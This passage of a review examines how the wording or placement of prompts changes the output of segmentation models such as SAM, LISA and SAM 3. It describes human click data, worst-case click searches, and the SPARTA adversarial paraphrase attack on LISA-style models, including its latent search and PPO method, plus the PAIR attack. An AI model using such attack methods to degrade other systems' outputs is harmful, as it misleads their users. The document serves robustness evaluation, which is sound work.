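Moskalenko and colleagues attribute the sudden drops to the model selecting only part of the object, such as a single slice of pepperoni when the target is the whole pizza. They accept that some of this is inevitable because the task is ambiguous, but argue that developers should try to minimise it.

Their explanation is hard to check from IoU alone. If a model outlines a part perfectly, its IoU equals the part's share of the whole object. A perfect outline of a slice that covers 8% of the pizza gets an IoU of 8%, but a meaningless blob could get the same score. The 8.4% in the table above could come from either.

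Other groups had described the same ambiguity. *Text and Click inputs for unambiguous open vocabulary instance segmentation* (2023) concludes that a single click cannot specify which part of an object to segment, so it adds a text prompt. According to *EdgeSAM*, SAM has trouble inferring from one point how large a region the user wants, but can easily infer it from a box. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) also maps SAM's IoU for every prompt position, and treats the variation as a problem of ambiguous prompts. In one of its examples, the user wants only the skin of a face, but SAM includes the hair.

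Ambiguity also complicates the comparison between SAM and SimpleClick. SAM was trained on masks of whole objects, parts and subparts, whereas *GraCo* (2024) describes SimpleClick as trained at the object level. A model that has rarely been trained to segment a pepperoni slice separately is more likely to return the whole pizza wherever the user clicks. This improves its score on TETRIS, where the correct masks show whole objects. Some of SimpleClick's advantage may therefore come from a closer match between its training and the test, and SAM might do better if users wanted slices.

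The test also scored only the mask that SAM estimated to be best. SAM returns three masks for a single click, and one of the other two may have been a good mask of the whole pizza. If so, SAM was able to outline the pizza but ranked a worse mask above it.

A different scoring method could separate these cases. *Semantic-SAM* (2023) compares the masks from one click with all the correct masks that the click could refer to, so a good outline of the slice counts as correct. Doing the same with TETRIS would require correct masks for the parts of each object. *GraCo* deals with the ambiguity earlier, by letting the user set how large a part the model should select.

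Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though. Two clicks a few pixels apart on the same slice are about equally ambiguous. If the model returns the slice for one and the pizza for the other, it is unstable even though both masks are reasonable. Further clicks should also make the user's intention clearer, so confusion between part and whole is a less convincing explanation for errors that remain after ten clicks on one object. In one of the other two SAM examples, the IoU was still only 61.6% after ten worst-case clicks, while the best sequence had reached 96.2%.

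Microscope images of cells usually contain fewer nested parts, so clicks on them should be less ambiguous. *One Click per Cell Type Suffices* (2026) tested a method built on SAM 3 with random clicks inside cells, repeating each test at least ten times. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that the click's position within a cell hardly matters, and links the smallest variation to the images with the fewest cell types, where a click is least likely to be ambiguous.

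But each run averages over many images, so good and bad clicks largely cancel out, even though a single click could still go badly wrong. With 1,000 independent images per run, for example, a standard deviation of 0.15 on individual images would shrink to about 0.005 between runs.

### Would anyone click there?

The location loss was supposed to rule out unrealistic clicks, but Moskalenko and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that some clicks still landed exactly on an object's outline. The 5% rule may have been too loose to prevent this. The 2024 paper doesn't say whether the 5% is relative to the starting click or to the last accepted one. If it is the last accepted one, ten 5% increases could raise the location loss by 63%.

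Real clicks support the criticism. Antonov and colleagues tested two simple guesses about where people click on the TETRIS photographs. One gave every point on the target the same probability, and the other gave points farther from the edge a higher probability. The real clicks were about twice as likely under the second guess as under the first. Neither guess fitted well, but people clearly prefer to click in the target's interior.

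Clicks on an outline are also among the most ambiguous, since two objects may meet there. If the search ends on an edge, few people would make the click it finds, and a wrong mask is easier to excuse. Such clicks make the gap look larger than it is for real users. The search's short range has the opposite effect, because it can miss plausible clicks that produce even worse masks. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

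A sequence of clicks can be implausible even if each click in it is plausible. If a user has a one in ten chance of making a click as bad as the one the search found, and the clicks are independent, the chance of ten such clicks in a row is one in ten billion. The worst first click is much more relevant to ordinary users, because it takes only one mistake.

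## Late 2024: a learned model of where people click

The click search of early 2024 used a geometric rule to keep its clicks plausible, but some still landed where hardly anyone would click. Antonov and colleagues presented an alternative in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *RClicks* estimates how likely a person is to click on each pixel of an object, based on 475,544 clicks by real people. The clicks cover every object in five collections of photographs: GrabCut, Berkeley, DAVIS, COCO-MVal and TETRIS.

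### Showing people the target without steering their clicks

The way researchers tell participants which object to select can change where people click. A written description comes closest to ordinary use, because the participant never sees the correct mask. But a description may not single out one of several similar objects, and it can't easily direct participants to the particular faulty patch of a mask they have to correct in the second round.

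Antonov and colleagues therefore used text only as a reference. On 100 TETRIS photographs, they compared text with four ways of showing the target and tested each one on different people. Participants saw the photograph for 1.5 seconds, then the target or its description for 2 to 2.5 seconds, then the photograph again. They had to wait another 1.5 seconds before they could click.

For each photograph, the team ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of click positions differ by more than chance would explain.

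| Display mode | What participants saw | Photographs with no significant difference from text |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | The object in its place on a grey background | 58% |
| Shifted cut-out | The same, then moved to the top-left corner | 56% |
| Silhouette | A black-and-white shape | 41% |
| Highlight | The whole photograph with a green line round the object | 37% |

The silhouette had drawn clicks towards the shape's geometric centre. The team expected this pull to be weaker if the object kept its normal appearance, and chose the plain cut-out for the rest of the study. The cut-out's lead over the shifted version is too small to mean much. If the cut-out had no effect on where people click, about 95% of the photographs should have passed the test, but fewer did, so it probably still has some influence.

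The full collection has 185,349 first clicks and 290,195 second clicks, from people using computers and phones. To get masks for the second round, the team ran the first clicks through SAM, SimpleClick and RITM and kept the best mask for each image, up to an IoU of 95%. Participants were therefore correcting fairly good masks, and the data contain much less about how people respond to a terrible mask after an unlucky first click.

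The team also discarded clicks that landed clearly outside the target. This removes careless work, but it also removes genuine slips of the hand.

### From clicks to a map of probabilities

A few dozen clicks on an object leave most of its pixels untouched, though many of those pixels are perfectly plausible places to click. Antonov and colleagues turned the scattered points into a continuous "clickability map" in five steps:

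1. Start with a value of zero at every pixel.
2. Add one wherever someone clicked.
3. Blur the result, so that each click also raises the values around it.
4. Multiply each value by a blurred version of the error mask, which marks the region the user is supposed to click on. In the first round this is the whole object.
5. Divide by the total, so that the values add up to 1.

As a formula, the probability of a click at pixel i is

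C(i) = K(i)·E(i) / Σⱼ K(j)·E(j)

where K is the blurred count of clicks and E is the blurred error mask. Multiplying by E removes probability that the first blur has spread far outside the target. E is itself blurred because the team accepted clicks just over the border.

If the first blur is too narrow, the map shows little beyond where the recorded clicks fell, and if it is too wide, the map loses people's preferences. The team tried twelve widths, from 0.01 to 120, and chose 5.

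These maps exist only for objects that people have clicked on. To predict maps for other objects and errors, the team trained a network on part of the TETRIS collection. The network receives the photograph, the correct mask and the error mask, and returns a probability for every pixel. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ C(i)·log(C(i)/Ĉ(i)), where C is the map from real clicks and Ĉ is the predicted map. It is zero when the maps are identical and grows as the prediction gives too little probability to places where people clicked.

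### How well the simulated clicks match real ones

The team compared the network with three simpler models on TETRIS photographs that were not in its training data. The uniform model gives equal weight to all points on the target, and the distance transform favours points far from the edge. The saliency model predicts where people look when they view a picture without a task.

| Model | Share of cases passing the two-sample test | Distance between simulated and real clicks | Likelihood of real clicks, relative to uniform |
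|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Distance transform | 0.14 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Saliency | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Learned clickability | 0.55 | 0.08 | 3.4 |

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated clicks would have to move to match the real ones, scaled by the object's width and height. On the other four collections, the learned model passed the test in 48% to 50% of cases, and the simpler models passed in at most 26%.

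Real groups of people also differ from one another, which helps put the pass rate of 55% in context. Clicks from computers and phones passed the same test for 70% of the TETRIS objects and for 62% to 68% of those in the other collections. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the test is easier to pass with fewer clicks.

For benchmarking, it matters more whether simulated clicks produce the same masks as real ones. With real first clicks on the TETRIS photographs, the largest SAM had a mean IoU of 63.9%, and the standard deviation of IoU across clicks on the same object averaged 20.4 points. With simulated clicks, the figures were 64.3% and 20.0 points. On the other collections, the mean IoUs for real and simulated clicks were usually within two points of each other. This comparison covers only the first click.

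### What happens to the scores

*RClicks* tests 33 trained versions of 11 methods. For each object and round, it ranks the possible click positions from least to most likely and divides them, in that order, into ten groups, each holding 10% of the total probability. The benchmark then runs up to 20 rounds for each group, drawing every click from that group, and counts the clicks needed to reach an IoU of 90%.

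The table gives results on the TETRIS photographs. CFR-ICL and GPCIS are click-based models from outside the SAM family.

| Model | Baseline clicks needed | Simulated human clicks needed | Average change per object | Increase from most to least likely group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR-ICL | 2.01 | 2.12 | +8.8% | +14.3% |
| SimpleClick, H | 2.26 | 2.36 | +6.9% | +10.8% |
| SAM, H | 2.66 | 2.66 | +6.0% | +8.5% |
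| SAM 2.1, smallest version | 2.99 | 3.11 | +9.8% | +3.4% |
| SAM-HQ, B | 3.13 | 3.35 | +16.4% | +10.7% |
| GPCIS | 3.39 | 3.87 | +19.6% | +56.4% |

Antonov and colleagues conclude that the baseline click underestimates annotation time by 5% to 29%, based on the average percentage change per object on DAVIS, COCO-MVal and TETRIS. But this average can rise even when the total number of clicks doesn't. If one object goes from one click to two and another from two to one, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, though the total is still three clicks. For SAM H, the average change is 6%, yet the mean number of clicks stays at 2.66. For SAM-HQ B, the mean rises by 7%, less than half the 16% in the table. The change in the mean is the better figure for budgeting a large labelling project.

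A model can do better with realistic clicks than with baseline ones. On COCO-MVal, SimpleClick H needed an average of 2.57 simulated human clicks, compared with 2.65 baseline clicks. It failed to reach 90% within 20 clicks on 24 of the 800 objects with baseline clicks, and on an average of 14.5 with simulated human clicks. The baseline's fixed rule may keep choosing unhelpful spots on a difficult object, where varied clicks are more likely to find a useful one.

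The ranking of models changed only a little between baseline and simulated clicks, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly, although the leader changed on two of the three main collections. On DAVIS, CFR-ICL was best with baseline clicks (4.24 against 4.30 for the largest SAM 2), but SAM 2 was best with simulated ones (4.39 against 4.53). A model's average performance did little to predict its robustness, which the team measured as the difference between the most and least likely groups.

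### The first click and the hardest objects

By this measure, SAM H is more robust than SimpleClick H on the TETRIS photographs, with an increase of 8.5% against 10.8%. The search for the worst clicks had found the opposite on the same photographs. Real first clicks also favour SimpleClick:

| First click on TETRIS photographs | Mean IoU, baseline click | Mean IoU, real clicks | Typical standard deviation between real clicks |
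|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleClick, H | 83.7% | 83.9% | 6 points |
| SAM, H | 62.5% | 63.9% | 20 points |

So SAM's first mask depends far more on where the person clicks, even though its total number of clicks varies less between groups. This is probably partly because a single click is ambiguous, and further clicks reduce the ambiguity.

Real clicks gave slightly better first masks on average than the baseline click here for both models, so the baseline did not overestimate average quality. For SAM H, real clicks also scored two points higher on COCO-MVal, but more than four points lower on DAVIS. A single baseline click never shows the variation from one person to another.

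To find difficult objects, Antonov and colleagues divided the standard deviation of IoU over real first clicks by the mean IoU, and called the result the noise-to-signal ratio. The ratio is 0.75 for an object with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 30 points, and 0.03 for one with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. DAVIS had the highest average ratio of the five collections, at 0.24.

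The ratio can be low even for objects that are hard to segment wherever people click. If every click gives an IoU close to 20%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio is 0.05 and the object looks easy. The team's plot of mean against standard deviation would show such an object.

### Sampling clicks and searching for the worst one

*RClicks* samples clicks from a distribution to estimate users' typical results and how much those results will vary. *TETRIS* instead used an optimiser to search for the clicks that worsened the segmentation most.

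Suppose that 99% of people's clicks on an object give an IoU of 90%, and the other 1% give 10%. The average is 89.2%. One click from each of the ten groups has about a 10% chance of including a bad one, so the object will usually look safe. It takes about 300 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including a bad click. A successful search would find the 10% IoU, but it wouldn't show that only 1% of people's clicks produce it.

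The least likely clicks are not necessarily the most harmful, either. Over 20 rounds on the TETRIS photographs, SAM-HQ B had a slightly higher average IoU with the least likely group of clicks than with the most likely one. Moskalenko and colleagues note that *RClicks* only samples clicks at random and treats the model as a black box. The least likely group therefore represents people who click in unusual places, not the worst plausible user.

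Using one group for all 20 rounds also assumes that the same person keeps clicking in unusual places. The published data don't identify individual participants, so they can't show whether people do this.

The two approaches can be combined. A search could minimise

IoU(f(x, c), M) − λ·log C(c)

where c is the click, C(c) is its probability on the learned map and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search would then accept an unlikely click only if it did enough extra damage. Alternatively, it could look only among the most likely positions that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Antonov and colleagues did neither, but the 2026 box study used a penalty fitted to real boxes.

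An optimiser would need a more accurate learned map than sampling does. The TETRIS collection has about 49 first clicks per object, so a region that attracts 1% of clicks will often have none in the data. The map's values in such a region come mostly from the blur and from what the network learned on other objects. An error in these values hardly affects an average over sampled clicks, but a search for the worst click may choose a point that people are unlikely to click, because the map overestimates its probability.

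### PointPrompt and other human prompts

*RClicks* participants clicked once and never saw the mask their click produced. *PointPrompt* (Quesada, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2024) instead collected whole sequences of clicks on 6,000 images in 16 sets, including animals, dolphins under water, medical images and seismic data. Three or four people worked on each set, placing positive and negative points. After each change they saw SAM's new mask, the correct mask and the IoU, and their task was to maximize the IoU.

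PointPrompt's participants saw a live score and could improve their prompts by trial and error, so the result is closer to a human search for the best prompts than to a sample of ordinary use. Even so, participants used about twice as many rounds of prompting as they needed to reach their best mask, and extra points often made the mask worse. In one example, adding one more point on a dolphin's tail changed the mask considerably.

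A second paper by Quesada, Fowler and colleagues, *Benchmarking Human and Automated Prompting in the Segment Anything Model* (2024), compared these prompts with six automatic strategies. The 29% human advantage that Jiang and colleagues cite comes from this paper and is an average over all six strategies, some of which are weak. Averaged over the 16 sets, human prompts had an IoU of 78%, compared with 39% for the saliency strategy and 68% for K-medoids, the best automatic strategy. K-medoids divides the correct mask into clusters and places a point at the centre of each.

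None of the six was the baseline click, and none placed its points to correct errors in SAM's mask, so the comparison doesn't show that people choose better points than those used in the standard test. People had the largest advantage on seismic images (84% against 59% for K-medoids on salt domes), while K-medoids was slightly better on skin lesions.

When Quesada and colleagues replaced the automatic positive points with human ones, IoU rose by an average of 36%, while replacing the negative points lowered it by 2%. After they retrained SAM's prompt encoder separately for each strategy, K-medoids beat all the others, including human prompts, on 11 of the 16 sets. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from people adapting to the original SAM.

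Automatic prompts can adapt too. *BALD-SAM* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) adds a small network to SAM and places each new point where the predicted mask varies most across plausible versions of that network. Over whole sequences of points, this method did better than PointPrompt's human participants in 8 of 14 categories.

All these data come from people who had to click. Moskalenko and colleagues report that when Myers-Dean and colleagues (2024) let people choose how to mark an object, more than 70% of the marks were circles and fewer than 15% were clicks.

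Some methods still placed clicks by geometric rules two years after *RClicks*. *RBA* (2026), a method for outlining blood vessels in eye scans, places its first test click in the middle of the thickest vessel. *MEOW* (2026), a method for 3D medical scans, picks 32 random points in the faulty region and clicks on the one farthest from the edge. The clickability model could not readily replace either rule, because Antonov and colleagues trained it on everyday photographs and excluded medical images from its scope. *SelectAnyTree* (2026), which separates individual trees in laser scans of forests, also starts with a central click, but describes it as "a best-case placement rather than a model of where a human would click".

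## 2025 and 2026: rewordings that keep the meaning and change the mask

A search can move between clicks or boxes in small steps, but not between sentences with the same meaning, because they may have few words in common. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) found a way to search among such sentences. Several members of the team had worked on the 2024 click studies.

### Questions that a model has to work out

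The team tested reasoning segmentation models, which accept a question or an indirect description instead of an object's name. One query is "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" The model must identify the object this refers to before outlining it. In LISA, the most widely used model of this type, a language model that also accepts images processes the query and produces a special marker. SAM's decoder then turns the vector behind that marker into a mask. LISA++ and GSVA are later models based on LISA.

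An adversarial paraphrase of such a query has to be grammatical, keep the original meaning and lower the IoU. The set P of plausible prompts therefore contains every grammatical sentence that means the same as the original, though it is hard to check whether a given sentence belongs in P.

### Searching near a sentence

The method relies on SONAR, a text autoencoder. Its encoder, E, turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and its decoder, D, turns a vector back into a sentence. SONAR learned this partly by translating between languages, so sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. For a query q₀, the search runs as follows:

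1. Encode the query: z₀ = E(q₀).
2. Draw 32 vectors from a Gaussian distribution, z ~ N(μ, diag(σ²)). The centre μ starts at z₀, and σ sets how far each number in the vector tends to stray from it.
3. Decode each vector into a sentence, run the segmentation model on it and calculate the reward, R = −IoU(f(x, D(z)), M). The less the mask overlaps with the correct mask M, the higher the reward.
4. Adjust μ and σ so that vectors with high rewards become more likely.
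5. Decode the new μ, save the sentence as a candidate and return to step 2.

This is a black-box search, though it needs the correct mask to calculate the reward.

Step 4 uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. A small network, V, learns to predict the reward for each vector. The difference R − V(z), rescaled over the 32 samples, is the advantage A. It is positive for a sentence that did more damage than V predicted. PPO then calculates

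l = min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where ρ shows how much more likely the adjusted distribution makes the vector than the old one did. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Making a harmful vector 50% more likely therefore earns no more than making it 20% more likely, so the search has no reason to take large steps.

The full quantity to minimise is

−λ_adv·mean(l) + mean((R − V(z))²) + λ_sim·‖μ − z₀‖²

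The λ_adv term favours damaging sentences, and the squared difference between R and V(z) trains the network V. The λ_sim term is the plausibility constraint, a penalty that grows as the centre of the search moves away from the original query.

Distance between vectors is only a rough measure of a change in meaning. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one of the numbers in SONAR's vectors tracked sentence length almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.96), so the penalty also discourages paraphrases that are much longer or shorter than the original. A nearby sentence may still differ in meaning, so the team checked the candidates after the search.

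### Deciding which paraphrases count

The check first removes duplicates and any sentence that doesn't lower the IoU. The remaining candidates have to pass three tests:

- Qwen3-32B, a language model, must give the pair of sentences 5 out of 5 for equivalence and grammar.
- The capitals and the final punctuation must match the original.
- The cosine similarity between the two sentences' vectors, calculated with a separate model, must be at least 0.825 (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction).

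From the sentences that pass, the protocol keeps the one that lowers the IoU most.

The team added the similarity test because language models accepted paraphrases that read like riddles. One attack turned "the youngest person" into a long sentence about lining everybody up in order of birth. Another replaced "the sauce" with "something fluid that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish", a description that fits oil or dressing equally well.

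To test the filter, the authors labelled 310 pairs of sentences themselves. The filter had a precision of 0.671, a recall of 0.847 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.749. These figures correspond to about 140 accepted pairs, of which the authors considered 94 valid and 46, about a third, invalid because the paraphrase changed the meaning or was otherwise unacceptable.

This probably inflates the reported success rates. If a third of the successes were invalid, a rate of 48.7% would fall to about 33%. The right correction could be smaller, because the 310 pairs weren't a random sample. They were selected to include many long paraphrases, which language models often misjudge. A query with an invalid paraphrase may also have had a valid one that worked.

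But the correction could also be larger, because the protocol keeps the most damaging paraphrase that passes the filter. A paraphrase that refers to a different object is likely to produce a very different mask, so this rule favours the paraphrases that the filter should have rejected. Choosing among several attacks makes this worse. If four attacks each supply one accepted paraphrase, and each paraphrase has a one in three chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is about 80%. The team also chose the 0.825 threshold on the same 310 pairs, so the filter may do slightly worse on new ones.

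The filter is too strict about capital letters and question marks. It rejects any paraphrase that drops one from the original, even though people often leave them out.

### Results for six models

Zinkovich and colleagues tested six trained versions of LISA, LISA++ and GSVA on 300 queries from each of two datasets, ReasonSeg and LLMSeg-40k. They compared their search with three other attacks:

- GBDA, a white-box attack, replaces individual words or parts of words.
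- PAIR asks Qwen3 for a harmful paraphrase, reports the resulting IoU back to it and asks again, ten times in all.
- The plain request asks Qwen3 once for a natural paraphrase and doesn't mention an attack.

An attack succeeds if it finds an accepted paraphrase that lowers the IoU by at least a set proportion. At a threshold of 10%, a fall in IoU from 60% to 54% counts. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on ReasonSeg at a threshold of 5%. The last column counts a query if any of the four attacks succeeded on it.

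| Success at a 5% relative drop (%) | Plain request | PAIR | SPARTA | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 7B | 32.9 | 27.6 | 47.4 | 78.5 |
| LISA explanatory, 7B | 29.0 | 26.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| LISA, 13B | 21.5 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 66.0 |
| LISA explanatory, 13B | 25.4 | 25.0 | 39.9 | 64.6 |
| LISA++, 7B | 22.8 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 63.9 |
| GSVA, 13B | 28.2 | 27.8 | 46.2 | 72.8 |

At a threshold of 10%, the combined attack succeeded on up to 68.7% of ReasonSeg queries (for LISA 7B) and up to 62.4% of LLMSeg-40k queries (for GSVA). GBDA was usually the weakest attack by far.

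The paper's main score averages the success rate over all thresholds. If the thresholds run from 0 to 100%, this average equals the mean share of IoU lost per query, with failed attacks counted as zero. SPARTA had the highest average for all six models on LLMSeg-40k and for four of them on ReasonSeg. PAIR scored higher on the other two, LISA++ (21.1% to 15.4%) and the explanatory 7B version of LISA (14.6% to 14.0%).

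SPARTA's lead may partly come from a larger search. The published settings list 100 rounds of 32 sentences, or 3,200 masks per query, while PAIR had ten attempts. The paper describes those ten attempts as matching SPARTA's number of iterations, which contradicts its own settings.

The 13B version of LISA resisted the combined attack better than the 7B version on both datasets, and the same was true of the two explanatory versions. Zinkovich and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust. No model was the most robust on both datasets.

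### One ordinary paraphrase is often enough

The plain request, which involves no search, succeeded on 21% to 33% of queries at the 5% threshold and 17% to 25% at the 10% threshold, depending on the model and dataset. On ReasonSeg at 5%, one plain request beat ten rounds of PAIR for four of the six models. The plain request's results avoid some of the inflation described above because there is only one paraphrase to choose from, but the filter's errors still affect them.

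This is the study's most important result for ordinary users, because it doesn't depend on anyone looking for a harmful sentence. But the protocol discards paraphrases that raise the IoU, so the paper doesn't show how often a plain rewording improves the mask. If improvements are as common as losses, rewording makes the results less predictable but not worse on average. The team also didn't search for the best wording, so there is no best-case IoU or gap to compare with those for clicks.

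Zinkovich and colleagues also acknowledge that some of SPARTA's paraphrases may sound unnatural to people. A paraphrase can be grammatical and keep the original meaning but still be something nobody would type.

### Short phrases in SAM 3

SAM 3 takes short noun phrases as prompts. Carion and colleagues didn't design it for long descriptions or for questions that need reasoning. Short phrases leave much less room for rewording, but the choice of noun can still decide whether the model finds anything.

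The broadest test so far is from November 2026. Islam and Miller (2026), in *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning*, prompted SAM 3 with five phrasings for every class of object in 13 labelling projects. Six of the projects used everyday photographs, two used aerial images and five used microscope images. The phrasings were:

- the class name
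- a synonym
- a hypernym, meaning a broader term, such as "vehicle" for "bus"
- the name with a true modifier, such as "phase contrast cell" for "cell"
- a short description of what the object looks like

They scored each phrasing with F1, which has the same formula as Dice but counts objects instead of pixels. An object counts as found if a predicted mask overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. For projects with several classes, the score is an average over the classes. The table shows some of the results.

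| F1 for SAM 3 | Best phrasing | Average of the five | Worst phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO animals | 0.916 | 0.628 | 0.353 |
| COCO vehicles | 0.765 | 0.477 | 0.082 |
| Aerial vehicles (iSAID) | 0.304 | 0.147 | 0.000 |
| Cell nuclei (BBBC038) | 0.742 | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| A172 cells (LIVECell) | 0.586 | 0.117 | 0.000 |

The average phrasing scored 62% to 75% as high as the best phrasing on everyday photographs, but only 20% to 48% as high on aerial and microscope images.

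For A172 cells, the prompt "cell" scored 0.586. The average across all five phrasings was a fifth of that, so the other four scored close to zero. One of them only added an accurate modifier to "cell" and scored zero. For the nuclei, "nucleus" scored 0.003 and "bright spots" scored 0.742.

The contrast between "nucleus" and "bright spots" is less surprising because Islam and Miller already knew that "bright spots" worked. They added the appearance descriptions after reading a comparison of the two phrases on the Data Science Bowl, the collection of microscope images that BBBC038 comes from. They attribute that comparison to the developers of SAM 3, but the figures match those that Archit and Pape (2026) had published in March in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*. Islam and Miller's study therefore confirms that the phrase works on these images, but it doesn't show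 that someone describing a new kind of image would think of an equally effective one.

### Singular and plural

Archit and Pape tried each phrase in the singular and the plural, which is about the smallest change a user could make, on four sets of microscope images. The table shows their results for the two sets where the task was to outline nuclei. The Data Science Bowl images show nuclei glowing against a dark background, and the PanNuke images show stained tissue. The score, mean segmentation accuracy, applies the IoU formula to counts of objects rather than pixels, then averages the results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It is stricter than Islam and Miller's F1, so the two can't be compared directly.

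| Phrase | Data Science Bowl, singular | Data Science Bowl, plural | PanNuke, singular | PanNuke, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell(s) | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.341 | 0.159 |
| nucleus / nuclei | about 0 | 0.085 | about 0 | about 0 |
| blob(s) | 0.103 | 0.416 | about 0 | 0.179 |
| bright spot(s) | 0.465 | 0.509 | about 0 | about 0 |
| irregular shape(s) | 0.489 | 0.427 | 0.379 | 0.319 |

Changing "blob" to "blobs" quadrupled SAM 3's score on the Data Science Bowl images, while changing "cell" to "cells" more than halved its score on PanNuke. Neither form is consistently better, although the singular and plural mean the same thing as prompts because SAM 3 looks for every matching object in either case.

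The prompt "nucleus" failed on PanNuke, although SAM 3's training data includes images from that dataset. The best phrase there was "irregular shape", which few pathologists would think to type.

### Which phrases mean the same?

Two phrases can pick out the same objects in one picture without having the same meaning. "Bright spots" and "nuclei" do this in a fluorescence image, where a dye makes the nuclei glow, but in PanNuke's tissue images "bright spots" finds none of the nuclei. *SPARTA*'s filter would probably have rejected the pair.

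*CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a method for labelling every pixel with SAM 3, has a strict rule for which terms count as equivalent. It allows aliases, spelling variants, singular and plural forms, and changes in hyphens or spaces. It excludes broader and narrower terms, parts, materials and attributes, because these may change which objects belong to the class. Of Islam and Miller's five phrasings, only the class name and the synonym would pass. Across the aerial and microscope projects, the class name averaged 0.266 and the synonym 0.054, so a large gap remains even under the strict rule. The appearance descriptions averaged 0.177, the names with a modifier 0.031 and the hypernyms 0.006.

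Some of the low scores in this test may not reflect mistakes by the model. If someone types "vehicle" and SAM 3 outlines every car, bus and lorry, it has followed the prompt correctly, but the test counts the cars and lorries as errors when the target is a bus. The gaps on everyday photographs therefore probably overstate the effect of rewording, though the scores for "blob" and "blobs" don't have this problem.

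Even close synonyms can be separate classes in a dataset. In an experiment in *TAG* (2026), replacing "cushion" with "pillow" raised SAM 3's IoU for cushions from 7.5% to 49.1%. But the dataset also had a "pillow" class. When both classes use the same prompt, their scores can tie, and the result depends on how ties are broken. When ties went to the pillow class, the IoU for cushions was 24.2%, which is about three times the original score but only about half of 49.1%.

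In these cases, the more plausible prompt gives the worse mask. "Nucleus" is the correct term and probably the one a biologist would type first, but it is the worst prompt, and the best is a phrase that most people would use only after "nucleus" had failed. Researchers who work with clicks have the opposite worry, that the worst prompt they find is one nobody would give.

### Why one word can empty the mask

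A poorly chosen word probably lowers SAM 3's estimate of how likely the named thing is to be in the image. A pixel attack lowered the same estimate in 2026. Carion and colleagues trained the model on hard negatives, phrases that resemble what is in the image but don't match it. This teaches the model to return nothing for such phrases, but it may also make the model reject an unfamiliar name for something that is there.

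Islam and Miller's tests with cars and aircraft support this explanation. SAM 3 found the object with every phrase they tried, and only its confidence changed. A lower confidence threshold can help in such cases, but it didn't help with "nucleus". They had already scored each phrase at the best of seven thresholds.

The wording around a class name can also affect the mask. According to *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026), SAM 3 returned no masks on any of the tested images when the prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, but the bare name worked. The paper attributes this to SAM 3 having been trained on bare names, which makes the longer form unlike the prompts it learned from. Many older models that match images to text work well with the longer form, so a developer might easily reuse it with SAM 3.

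Other failures are weaker evidence about the effect of wording. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 produced no segmentation at all for "iris" or "sclera". *Medical SAM3* (2026) describes a similar failure on polyps in endoscopy images, which further training on medical images fixed. *MedSAM3* (2025) found that SAM 3 almost completely failed on the Data Science Bowl images and suggests that the model confuses similar medical terms. A failure with one correct term shows that the model doesn't connect that term with the image. To show whether the wording was the problem, a test must also try a second phrase for the same object, as Archit and Pape's did for the Data Science Bowl.

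### Choosing a phrase

Because the best phrase is hard to guess, researchers have begun to choose phrases by testing them. Pei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* that two prompts with similar vectors can give markedly different masks, so they rank candidate phrases by Dice score on labelled examples and combine the best ones. In Islam and Miller's study, 20 labelled images were enough to find a phrase and threshold that scored 0.726 on the nuclei, close to the best possible 0.742.

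Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-SAM3*, select phrases for aerial and satellite images without labels. They keep the class name, and add a description only if it finds areas that the name missed and doesn't take over areas that SAM 3 confidently assigns to another class. The description has to pass this test in at least four of five groups of images. Without labels, though, they can't check whether the added areas are correct.

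Not every system is this sensitive. *Adapting Open-Weight MLLMs to Generate Point Prompts for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2026) tests a language model that reads an instruction and places clicks on mitochondria, which a version of SAM then outlines. Its training included 35 wordings of the instruction. With five new wordings, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.732, compared with 0.736 for the standard wording. The varied wordings in training may explain this stability, but the test covers only one kind of object and the results are only averages over 753 images.

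None of these studies of SAM 3 ran a search like *SPARTA*'s. They tried short lists of phrases, so better or worse ones may exist, although none can score below the zeros already recorded. The studies also don't report how often people would type each phrase. *RClicks* supplied that kind of information for clicks, and the box study of January 2026 could fit its penalty to boxes that people had drawn. Without a similar record of what people type, researchers can check whether a phrase is correct but can't estimate how likely a user is to choose it.

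## January 2026: a search for harmful boxes that people could have drawn

Moskalenko and colleagues released BREPS, their method for testing box prompts, in January 2026, and it appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March. It combines the search in *TETRIS* with human data like that in *RClicks*. The team recorded boxes that people drew and used them to build the penalty for the search.

### How 2,500 people drew 25,000 boxes

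Moskalenko and colleagues picked 50 objects from each of ten datasets, seven of everyday photographs and three of medical images. They recruited 2,500 people through Toloka, a crowdsourcing site, half of them on computers and half on phones. Each person drew one box on each of ten images, which gave 50 boxes per object.

For each image, a participant went through three stages:

1. The image appeared for three seconds.
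2. The target appeared for another three seconds, with everything else greyed out.
3. The full image came back without the marking, and the participant drew one box.

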